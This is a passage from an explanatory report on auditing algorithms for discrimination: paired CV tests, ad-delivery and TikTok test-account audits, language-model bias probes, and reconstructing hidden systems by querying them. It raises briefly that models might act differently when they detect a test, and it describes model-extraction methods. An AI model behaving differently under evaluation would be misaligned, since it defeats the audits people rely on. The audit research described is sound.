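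None of this repeals Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch and can't bind a court, so job applicants can still sue under the procedure Congress wrote in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) tells employers that they remain liable even if the guidelines are withdrawn. States can also act, and fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in employment, lending and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Even the June opinion allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, alongside other facts.

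Local Law 144 itself does not penalize a bad result. An employer may publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software if it has the audit done on time and posts the summary. But a rejected applicant's lawyer can read that summary, and a bad ratio is now more likely to bring a New York employer a private lawsuit than an EEOC investigation.

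## What do matched test cases and test accounts reveal?

A bias test on past decisions can show that women did worse than men, but the men and women in the records also differ in other ways, such as experience and the jobs they applied for. A paired test removes those differences by comparing two applications that differ only in a signal of gender, such as the first name.

### From house-hunting to CVs

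Researchers first used matched tests to study discrimination by people. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and academics documented racial discrimination that the law did not yet forbid. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored much larger studies, in which Black and white testers posed as equally qualified home-seekers and recorded how landlords and estate agents treated them.

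Two human testers never differ in race alone. One may be friendlier or better dressed, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Written applications avoid both problems. In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, typically sending four CVs to each. They gave the invented applicants names common among either white or Black Americans. About 9.7% of the CVs with white-sounding names led to a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names.

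Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same CV under two names, because the recruiter might have noticed. They assigned names at random to similar CVs and relied on the averages. Software that scores each file separately has no such memory, so an auditor can submit an identical CV twice and make every pair an experiment in its own right. (Chatbots and other language models may answer the same question differently each time, which complicates the comparison.)

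### Counting the pairs

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 CVs and submits each one to the employer's ranking software twice, once as James and once as Emma.

| | Emma shortlisted | Emma rejected |
|---|---|---|
| James shortlisted | 240 | 60 |
| James rejected | 35 | 665 |

The software shortlists James 300 times (30%) and Emma 275 times (27.5%), a gap of 2.5 percentage points. In 905 pairs the name made no difference to the result, so all the evidence about the gap comes from the other 95. If neither name had an advantage overall, those 95 pairs would split like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

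z = (60 − 35) / √(60 + 35) ≈ 2.56

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 4.4 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had submitted 1,000 CVs as James and a different 1,000 as Emma and found the same selection rates as in the paired test, z would be only 1.24, because some of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of CVs. The auditor would need about 4,300 CVs under each name to match the paired test's z of 2.56.

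The auditor should report the 95 CVs whose outcomes differed between the two names, as well as the 2.5-point gap. If the software is deterministic, the first name decided the outcome for all 95, including the 35 that did better under the name Emma. If the pairs had split 48 to 47, the gap would have almost vanished, but the first name would still have decided 95 outcomes.

Emma's impact ratio is 0.92, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Unlike the ratio, the paired test gives a lawyer evidence that the software treats the same qualifications differently. That is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, so the federal retreat from disparate impact matters less here. Lawyers could still argue about whether software that nobody designed to favour men can discriminate intentionally. New York's Local Law 144 requires selection or scoring rates but not a paired test.

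### What changing a name leaves out

The 1,000 pairs compare only two names. Emma was an uncommon name for American girls born in the 1970s and the most popular one in 2008, while James has been common for generations. The software may therefore be reacting to Emma's apparent youth. Names also signal social class, and Vecchione and colleagues list the difficulty of signalling only one characteristic among the main weaknesses of these studies. An auditor can reduce the problem by using many names for each sex, matched for typical birth year and parents' education. If the gap persists across most of them, sex becomes the more plausible explanation.

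A paired test can also miss discrimination. Suppose the software ignores names but shortlists 40% of applicants with northern postcodes and 20% of those with southern ones. If 80% of white applicants live in the north and 80% of Black applicants live in the south, the selection rates are 36% and 24%, an impact ratio of 0.67. Changing only the name would produce no difference in any of the 1,000 pairs. The test would also miss software that deducts points for career breaks, because James's CV would contain the same break as Emma's.

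If the auditor ran a second set of pairs in which only the postcode changed, they would find a gap of 20 points. But someone has to think of testing postcodes, and the result is evidence about race only when the auditor adds data on where people of each race live. A bias test on past decisions would have found the racial gap without anyone suspecting the postcode.

The results also depend on which CVs the auditor uses. Suppose the software gives whole-number scores, deducts two points for a woman's name and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. The deduction changes the outcome only for CVs that would otherwise score 70 or 71. If 6% of the real female applicants are in that range, it lowers women's selection rate by six percentage points. If the auditor has invented 1,000 excellent candidates who all score above 80, it changes no outcomes. Comparing scores instead of shortlists would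 reveal the deduction in every pair, but not how many real applicants it hurts. Using real CVs from the employer's files solves this problem, if the employer provides them.

Most paired tests of hiring stop at the callback, and a test of the ranking software alone stops even earlier. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review by Lincoln Quillian and others of more than 100 paired-test studies of hiring. Only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

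### Five ways to audit an online platform

An auditor can submit a CV to a hiring tool and get back a score, but a social network has no equivalent file to submit, because what it shows depends on the account, its history and what everyone else is doing. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted the field studies to this setting and described five designs, which researchers still use as a standard classification.

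| Design | What the auditor does | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's code | Only in part, because behaviour also depends on the data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks real users what they saw, or collects data they donate | Rarely, because users differ in many ways |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and saves the replies | Rarely, without random assignment |
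| Sock puppet audit | Runs automated test accounts that pose as users | Yes, for the traits the auditor assigns |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Yes, if the auditor assigns their tasks |

Scraping is useful for finding out what a platform contains. In 2014 a journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix pages one after another and counted 76,897 film categories, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Such a count does not show which users Netflix steers towards which films.

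Donated data comes from real users. The Markup, an American news organisation, recruited a panel of people who installed a custom browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Automatic recording matters because memory is unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports on sensitive questions were wrong as much as half the time. A panel needs enough people from each group, and people may refuse to share data about their health or money, where discrimination could do the most harm. Even with a perfect panel, if women see fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than men, the cause could be the platform, the advertisers' instructions or the women's own browsing.

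Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourced audits, partly because automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Most large audits since then have still used automated accounts.

### Who sees a job advertisement

Some studies use real users and vary the advertisement. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Each time it has space to show a user an advertisement, it runs an automatic auction that takes into account the advertiser's bid and the user's estimated likelihood of responding. An advertisement aimed equally at men and women can therefore reach mostly men.

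For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought hundreds of advertisements for a little over $8,500. They ran sets of them at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed only the text or picture. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies one that was 75% Black.

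Facebook reported the sex and location of the people an advertisement reached but not their race, so the researchers used location to infer race. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload a list of 400,000 white voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state, including Charlotte and Greensboro. They then counted a view in Raleigh as a view by a white person. A second list swapped the races and locations, in case an advertisement was simply more popular in one place. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of views that came from outside the chosen areas.

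The researchers could also separate some of the causes of the skew. Raising the daily budget for one advertisement from $1 to $50 changed its audience from more than 55% men to less than 45%, which suggests that women cost more to reach. To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the software could still read the image. Ads with stereotypically male pictures still reached different audiences from ads with stereotypically female ones. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

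These results applied to the researchers' own advertisements, and Facebook had a possible defence for the skew in the job advertisements. American employment law can excuse a skew that reflects real differences in qualifications, as MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) explains in its report on a follow-up study. That study paired jobs with the same requirements, such as driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to more men and the Instacart one to more women, a difference that qualifications can't explain.

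### Testing the court-ordered remedy

Under its 2022 settlement of the housing case with the Justice Department, Meta had to build a "Variance Reduction System", which adjusts bids while a housing advertisement is running so that the people who see it resemble the audience eligible to see it. "Variance" here means the share of views that would have to move between groups to match that audience. If men account for 40% of an advertisement's views and 50% of the eligible audience, the variance is 10%.

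An outside reviewer checked Meta's compliance using summary figures that Meta supplied, and ran no advertisements of its own. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report 36 experiments in which they placed the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches on Meta's mitigation system, and once without the label. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it.

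That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated those figures by averaging results from advertisements that the system had already adjusted, which assumes that the system works. The comparison between types of advertisement depends less on that assumption. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to jobs and credit, where the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled a hair-product advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without any label.

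Switching the system on also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of the six experiments with the hair-product advertisement, both groups compared saw less of it. The settlement's measure doesn't capture this loss because it counts views, not people. By that measure, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would be perfectly balanced. Court oversight of the system was set to run until 27 June 2026.

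In Europe, outside tests have shifted the burden of proof onto the company being tested. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed real job advertisements on Facebook in Britain and found that 96% of the people shown an advertisement for mechanics were men, while 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses were women. It ran similar tests in the Netherlands, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that this research was enough to establish a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Meta failed to rebut the presumption, and the institute ruled that the company should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reports for CNN. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

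All these audits depend on knowing who saw the advertisement. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a state agency's Google campaign for people starting businesses, which was meant to reach men and women equally. The campaign consistently favoured users whom Google labelled male. But Google labels some users "unknown", and they are more likely to be people with little online activity, who tend to be poorer, or people with non-binary identities. An audit that leaves them out has the same problem as one that leaves out job applicants who never stated their sex.

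### Test accounts on TikTok

Auditors vary the user instead when they want to learn what one person sees over days or weeks. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new accounts every week for 27 weeks. Each account appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, Democratic accounts watched up to 400 Democratic-leaning videos, Republican accounts watched up to 400 Republican-leaning ones, and neutral accounts skipped this step. For the next six days, the accounts watched whatever TikTok recommended.

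*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026) found that the Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their party than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the other side. The difference appeared in all three states and persisted after the researchers allowed for likes, views, shares, comments and follower numbers.

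The random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the accounts caused the asymmetry, but it doesn't reveal what inside TikTok did. The company might have favoured one party, or the algorithm might have learned from millions of real users that Democrats watch hostile videos to the end more often than Republicans do. Only 323 of the 567 runs met the researchers' criteria, partly because TikTok detected and shut down some accounts. The researchers could classify only the 23% of unique videos that came with English transcripts, though they report that the remaining videos looked similar. The study was supposed to continue into January 2025, but TikTok's improved bot detection ended it in November.

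A much smaller audit directly tested compliance with a legal duty, the EU Digital Services Act's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In December 2025, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany. The accounts in each pair shared a gender and an interest, but their birth dates made one user 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The researchers kept the pairs for beauty, fitness and gaming, and dropped a fourth on politics because their software couldn't classify its videos reliably. Over ten days, TikTok showed the six accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising.

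The minors saw few of the formal advertisements that TikTok sells, and the researchers found no sign that TikTok matched these to the minors' interests. But influencers' paid promotions and brands' own posts closely matched those interests, with a profiling effect five to eight times as strong as the one for formal advertisements shown to adults. The Act counts promotion as advertising only if the platform is paid for it, so TikTok could comply with the ban while its algorithm targeted minors with other commercial videos.

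The finding about the law's definition is convincing, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers' significance test treats each advertisement as a separate observation, but one early "like" can influence everything shown to an account afterwards, so the sample for comparing minors with adults is closer to three pairs than to 1,346 advertisements. The results also differed between pairs. Advertising made up 5% of the minor's feed and 23% of the adult's in the fitness pair, but 26% of the minor's and 23% of the adult's in the beauty pair.

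### The history a test account lacks

Solarova and colleagues established each account's interests in one day by having it watch up to 25 relevant videos. A real 16-year-old may have used TikTok for years, follow classmates and linger on some videos without liking them. The only indication of a test account's age was its date of birth. If TikTok also estimates age from behaviour, it may have classified the test accounts as adults with a false date of birth, and real teenagers might get different treatment.

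Race is even harder to simulate, because a TikTok profile has no field for it. An auditor would have to imitate it through the videos an account watches, and would then be testing their own idea of what Black or white users like. The advertising studies avoid this problem because real people with their own histories see the advertisements.

Auditors can check whether a platform's recommendations match the profile a test account was trained to have. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 accounts that researchers trained to appear left-wing or right-wing. Before the main test, the researchers requested lists of recommended videos without playing them, because playing a video could have changed the recommendations. They retrained accounts whose recommendations didn't match the intended leaning and excluded those that still failed. This confirms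 that the remaining accounts represent the intended leanings, but it also removes users who are hard for TikTok to classify.

The device can also matter. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports that most earlier audits of TikTok used its website, and introduces a way to test the mobile app instead. Solarova and colleagues, who also used the website, noticed that TikTok sometimes labelled the same advertising differently in the app.

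*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that automated accounts reveal an algorithm's starting tendencies without the influence of a user's own activity. Their limited history makes them useful for studying what a platform offers new users, but less useful for estimating how it affects established users.

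## How are language models probed for bias, and how stable are the results?

The paired test works best on software that scores every CV and always gives the same CV the same score. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text in response to a written prompt. By default, it doesn't score every CV, and its response to the same CV can vary. An employer can ask it for a yes or no, a mark out of ten, a salary estimate or a paragraph of advice, and a model that treats men and women alike in one of these tasks may treat them differently in another.

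The answers also vary from run to run. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, normally picking each piece at random from the likely candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always pick the likeliest piece, but some variation remains. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) sent eight models the same question three times at that setting, and the answer changed in 6.3% of cases.

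The results also depend on the prompt. A scoring formula takes only the CV as input, but a language model also receives instructions written by the employer or vendor, so an auditor has to choose or obtain those instructions as well as the CVs.

### The parts of a probe

A probe starts with a template, which is a prompt with a gap in it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the firm, job title and location from a real job advertisement. They filled the gap with a candidate's profile, and the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. The profiles came in pairs that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively common among either Black or white Americans.

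A scoring rule turns the answers into numbers. Gao and colleagues counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If the model writes a paragraph, people or another language model must judge how favourable it is, and both make mistakes. The auditor then estimates the gap between the two groups and the uncertainty around it. For yes-or-no answers at temperature zero, McNemar's test works as it does for ranking software. At higher temperatures, the auditor should send each version several times.

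The hardest part is the uncertainty that comes from the wording. Suppose an auditor wants to know the average gap between James and Emma over all reasonable ways of asking a model to screen CVs. The gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and between CVs with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each pair of yes-or-no answers also contains random noise of 40 points. If the auditor uses *w* wordings and *n* CVs and sends each pair *r* times, the standard error of the estimated gap is:

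√(3²/*w* + 15²/*n* + 40²/(*n* × *r*))

| Design | Pairs of answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 CVs, each pair sent once | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1 wording, 1,000 CVs, each pair sent ten times | 10,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10 wordings, 100 CVs for each, each pair sent once | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

Repeating the same prompts ten times barely reduces the error, while spreading the same number of questions over ten wordings halves it. An auditor with only one wording also can't measure how much the gap varies between wordings, and would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points from the other two sources of variation. That is less than half the true figure, and is correct only if the employer always uses that exact wording.

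### What recent hiring tests found

Gao and colleagues sent 24,024 pairs of profiles to each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, returned a yes for profiles with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

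Swapping the name changed the answer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 15% of pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal between generations of models, although only one of their models dates from 2023. They also used only one prompt and did not let the models reason before answering, so another prompt might have produced different gaps.

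*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how much the prompt affects bias in hiring decisions. The researchers took real CVs of IT workers, varied the signals of race and sex, and told the models in every prompt not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates.

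They also tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Meta as the employer:

| Prompt | Form of answer | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With details about Meta and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Reasoning, then yes or no | In favour of Black candidates again |

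(Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so the researchers replaced it with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.)

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those passages. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one test, signals of race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

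These gaps may be larger or smaller in real hiring, because the CVs came from one occupation and most prompts had no detailed job description. But the experiment shows that a finding of little bias can apply only to the prompts tested. An auditor who ran only the simple test would have correctly reported almost no bias for those prompts, but missed the bias that the same models showed when a paragraph about the company was added.

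The direction of the bias can also change with the question. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions that signalled different combinations of sex and ethnic group. Each model was run in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for women. The five included DeepSeek and Llama models, and Gao and colleagues had found models in both families that favoured women in yes-or-no decisions.

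Sex alone explains only part of the salary gap. The women's CVs also contained phrases such as "people manager" where the men's had "technical lead". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of eight combinations of model and role. Changing the descriptions from typically female to typically male raised it in all eight. Even so, a vendor could truthfully report that its model slightly favours women at the screening stage, while an employer uses the same model to suggest lower salaries for them.

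### Models that pass direct questions

Developers train language models not to give openly prejudiced answers, so some researchers test for bias indirectly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that test whether a model relies on a stereotype when it doesn't have enough information to answer. GPT-4 correctly said it didn't have enough information 98% of the time.

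Bai and colleagues then tried a word-association test adapted from psychology. The model receives a shuffled list of, for example, seven words about weddings and seven about offices, and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of wedding words paired with Julia, plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, and an answer with no pattern scores about 0. If the model pairs Julia with three of the wedding words and Ben with six of the office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Across eight models, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

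Some of these associations may have little to do with people, because "white" and "black" also have meanings unrelated to race. In one run, GPT-4 paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the researchers used African names instead. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) avoids that ambiguity and still reports a similar contrast in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

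The result can also depend on whether the model is set to reason before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models with 15 of the stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 when it answered immediately and 0.18 when it reasoned first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning made almost no difference (0.52 and 0.49).

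*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) came somewhat closer than word-pairing tests to measuring how models make decisions about people. The researchers signalled race through dialect, using tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it associated them with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but when they showed it only the dialect, the top words included "suspicious" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the language models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

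The test in that study was unrealistic, since courts don't decide cases from a tweet, and its newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that three more recent models still gave the African American English tweets worse ratings for traits such as intelligence and articulateness. The gap generally widened when a model was given both versions of a tweet together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. A tool that ranks applicants against one another could therefore be more biased than a test of one applicant at a time suggests.

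Auditors should be careful about using contrived bias tests to choose between products. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared such tests with ones based on realistic uses. The model that did best on the contrived tests was the least biased on the realistic ones no more often than would be expected by chance.

### Order, format and wording

When a model is asked to choose between two CVs, a preference for the one listed first can look like a preference for one applicant. Suppose a model picks the first CV 60% of the time, whoever the applicant is. If the auditor always lists Emma before James, she will beat him by 20 percentage points because of the order, not her sex. Listing each pair in both orders cancels this effect. But a model that always picks the first CV would then produce a perfect tie, so the auditor should also report how often the choice changed with the order.

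Such effects are often larger than the bias the auditor is looking for. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of two names influenced models' choices more than the sex, age, popularity or race associated with the names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs with six forms of answer, including scores, rankings and choices between two candidates. They found little or no bias from names, but when models chose between two candidates, the order of presentation significantly affected the choice. According to *Beyond the Name* (2026), audits typically use comparisons between two candidates without checking for order effects.

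A third study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less evidence of bias from names. Its 36 preplanned comparisons covered hiring, lending and medical triage. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance alone. None remained significant after a correction for this, according to the review of earlier work in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Having the model rank applications instead of rating them separately had effects about as large as the differences between groups.

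These results mean that nobody can give a single figure for the bias of a language model, but they don't refute those of Karvonen and Marks, who used different prompts. Rankings of models by bias are also unreliable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models and found that the tests could detect bias but generally ranked the models differently.

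Wording alone has a smaller effect. Gan and colleagues asked their eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, each phrased in five ways with the same meaning. The answer changed in 17.1% of cases, but some of that was ordinary variation between runs. With three phrasings, it changed in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% when the same question was asked three times in identical words.

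Changes beyond phrasing affect the results more. Gan and colleagues also varied the task, the tone and the role they gave the model, and compared ways of allocating 200 questions per model. Audits that used only one template misestimated the model's average bias score by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points for audits that spread the questions over hundreds of templates.

Sometimes the prompt reveals what the test is about. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six models to continue sentences about people with attributes such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or read like a test instruction, the models wrote "they" more often and "he" less often. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted the measured bias or reversed its direction. It would be a serious problem for any audit if models behaved differently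 when they detected a test, but a change of pronoun doesn't establish that they detected one.

### Testing the product in use

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the prompts that people really use. For an automated screening tool, the test would need the vendor's own instructions, the employer's job advertisements and a sample of real CVs. Averaging over a hundred other wordings would measure the effect of prompts that aren't used on the employer's applicants. If recruiters type their own questions, the auditor needs a sample of those instead. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used real ChatGPT conversations to study whether users' names affected the answers. It points out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, so a hiring test could miss much of what a chatbot does. An outside auditor normally can't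 collect real conversations without the company's help.

The auditor should also test the whole product, not just the model inside it. Most products add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models and found that information about a person's group could produce different biases when it appeared in the system prompt instead of the user's message. An auditor who buys access to the same model and writes a new prompt may therefore get results that don't apply to the employer's tool. Roy and colleagues also treat the prompts, screening rules and answer format as parts of the system under audit. A vendor can change any of these, or the model, after the audit. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024 and to no significant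 gap in 2026.

Because of such changes, an auditor should also report results for a range of plausible prompts. "The gap was between −1 and 9 points across 20 prompts, with a median of 3" is more useful to an employer than "the gap was 3 points". The auditor should publish the prompts too, or at least give them to the regulator, since nobody can interpret the range without them.

Someone still has to decide which attributes to vary, just as an auditor of the ranking software has to think of testing postcodes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model read 30 applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. The researchers then used a language model to write two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and ran paired tests on seven models. They looked for influences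 that rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning.

In hiring decisions, the researchers found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and of candidates with Black-sounding names. Their method also found influences that a test of names alone would have missed. For example, two of Google's Gemma models had loan approval rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher when the applicant wrote formally. To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret preferences in 40 trials, and the method detected them in 34.

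The automatic rewriting is a weak point because it may change more than the intended attribute. The researchers' quality check rejected 42% of the suggested attributes, but some flawed ones may have passed. The hiring test also used only one job description, for a software engineer.

### The other meaning of "probing"

All these probes test a model's behaviour, which requires only black-box access. Machine-learning researchers also use "probing" for a technique that requires white-box access. As a language model processes a text, it calculates lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the activations whether an applicant described in the text is a woman. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the applicant's sex, but the model may not use that information in its decision.

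Karvonen and Marks tested whether language models used information about sex and race when screening CVs. They averaged a model's activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents sex. They did the same for race. They then shifted the model's activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups while it screened CVs. The gaps in interview rates between groups fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, which is good evidence that information along those directions had been affecting the decisions.

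The researchers could change activations only in models whose internal parameters anyone can download, such as Gemma and Mistral. For GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, they could change only the prompts. A law or settlement that gives an auditor the right to "probe" a model should therefore state which kind of probing it means.

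## How much of a hidden system can be reconstructed from its outputs?

A paired test checks one factor at a time, such as whether the name on a CV changes its score. To find everything that affects the score, an auditor has to reconstruct the system. The least ambitious reconstruction identifies only which inputs matter, for example that career breaks affect the score and hobbies don't. A more ambitious one fits a surrogate model that imitates the whole system. The hardest task is to recover the system's actual parameters, the numbers inside its formula, such as a deduction of exactly four points for each year of a career break.

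### Recovering a simple rule exactly

A few well-chosen queries can reveal everything about a very simple system. Suppose the ranking software starts every applicant on the same number of points, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each year of experience, each mark in a skills test and each year of career break:

score = *b* + *e* × experience + *t* × test mark + *c* × career break

The auditor knows the form of the rule but none of its four numbers. Four queries are enough to find them.

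| Experience | Test mark | Career break | Score returned | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | *b* = 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 43 | *e* = 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40.5 | *t* = 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 | *c* = −4 |

If the rule is a simple sum, the auditor can now calculate anyone's score without the software. An applicant with ten years of experience, a test mark of 60 and a two-year break would get 40 + 30 + 30 − 8 = 92. The auditor should send that CV as a fifth query to check. If the software returns 85, the rule isn't a simple sum, and the four numbers describe only the nearly empty CVs that the auditor sent.

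The choice of queries matters as much as their number. If all four CVs had included a two-year break, an auditor could not have separated the deduction for the break from the starting score.

Many systems return only a decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income reaches a secret threshold somewhere between $0 and $128,000. The auditor tries the midpoint, $64,000, and the lender refuses, so the threshold is higher. The next midpoint is $96,000, which the lender approves. The auditor continues with $80,000 (approved), $72,000 (refused), $76,000 (approved), $74,000 (approved) and $73,000 (refused). Each answer halves the range, so after seven queries the auditor knows that the threshold is above $73,000 and no higher than $74,000. Ten more queries would locate it to within a dollar.

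This search works only if the answer changes once as income rises. If the lender also refused everyone who earned between $100,000 and $110,000, none of the seven queries would have revealed it.

### Why large models are harder

A rule that adds up a hundred inputs is still easy to reconstruct, taking 101 queries. Reconstruction gets harder when the inputs interact. If the lender sets a separate income threshold in each of 1,000 postcodes, finding them all takes 7,000 queries. If a system has 30 yes-or-no inputs and may treat every combination differently, there are more than a billion combinations to test. Language models are harder still, because they accept almost any text and have billions of parameters.

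Security researchers have studied the problem as a form of theft. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, two services that sold predictions, and then tried to recover them using only queries. The services returned a confidence value with each prediction, such as an 80% chance that a borrower will repay. In logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions, the confidence *p* is just a linear score in disguise:

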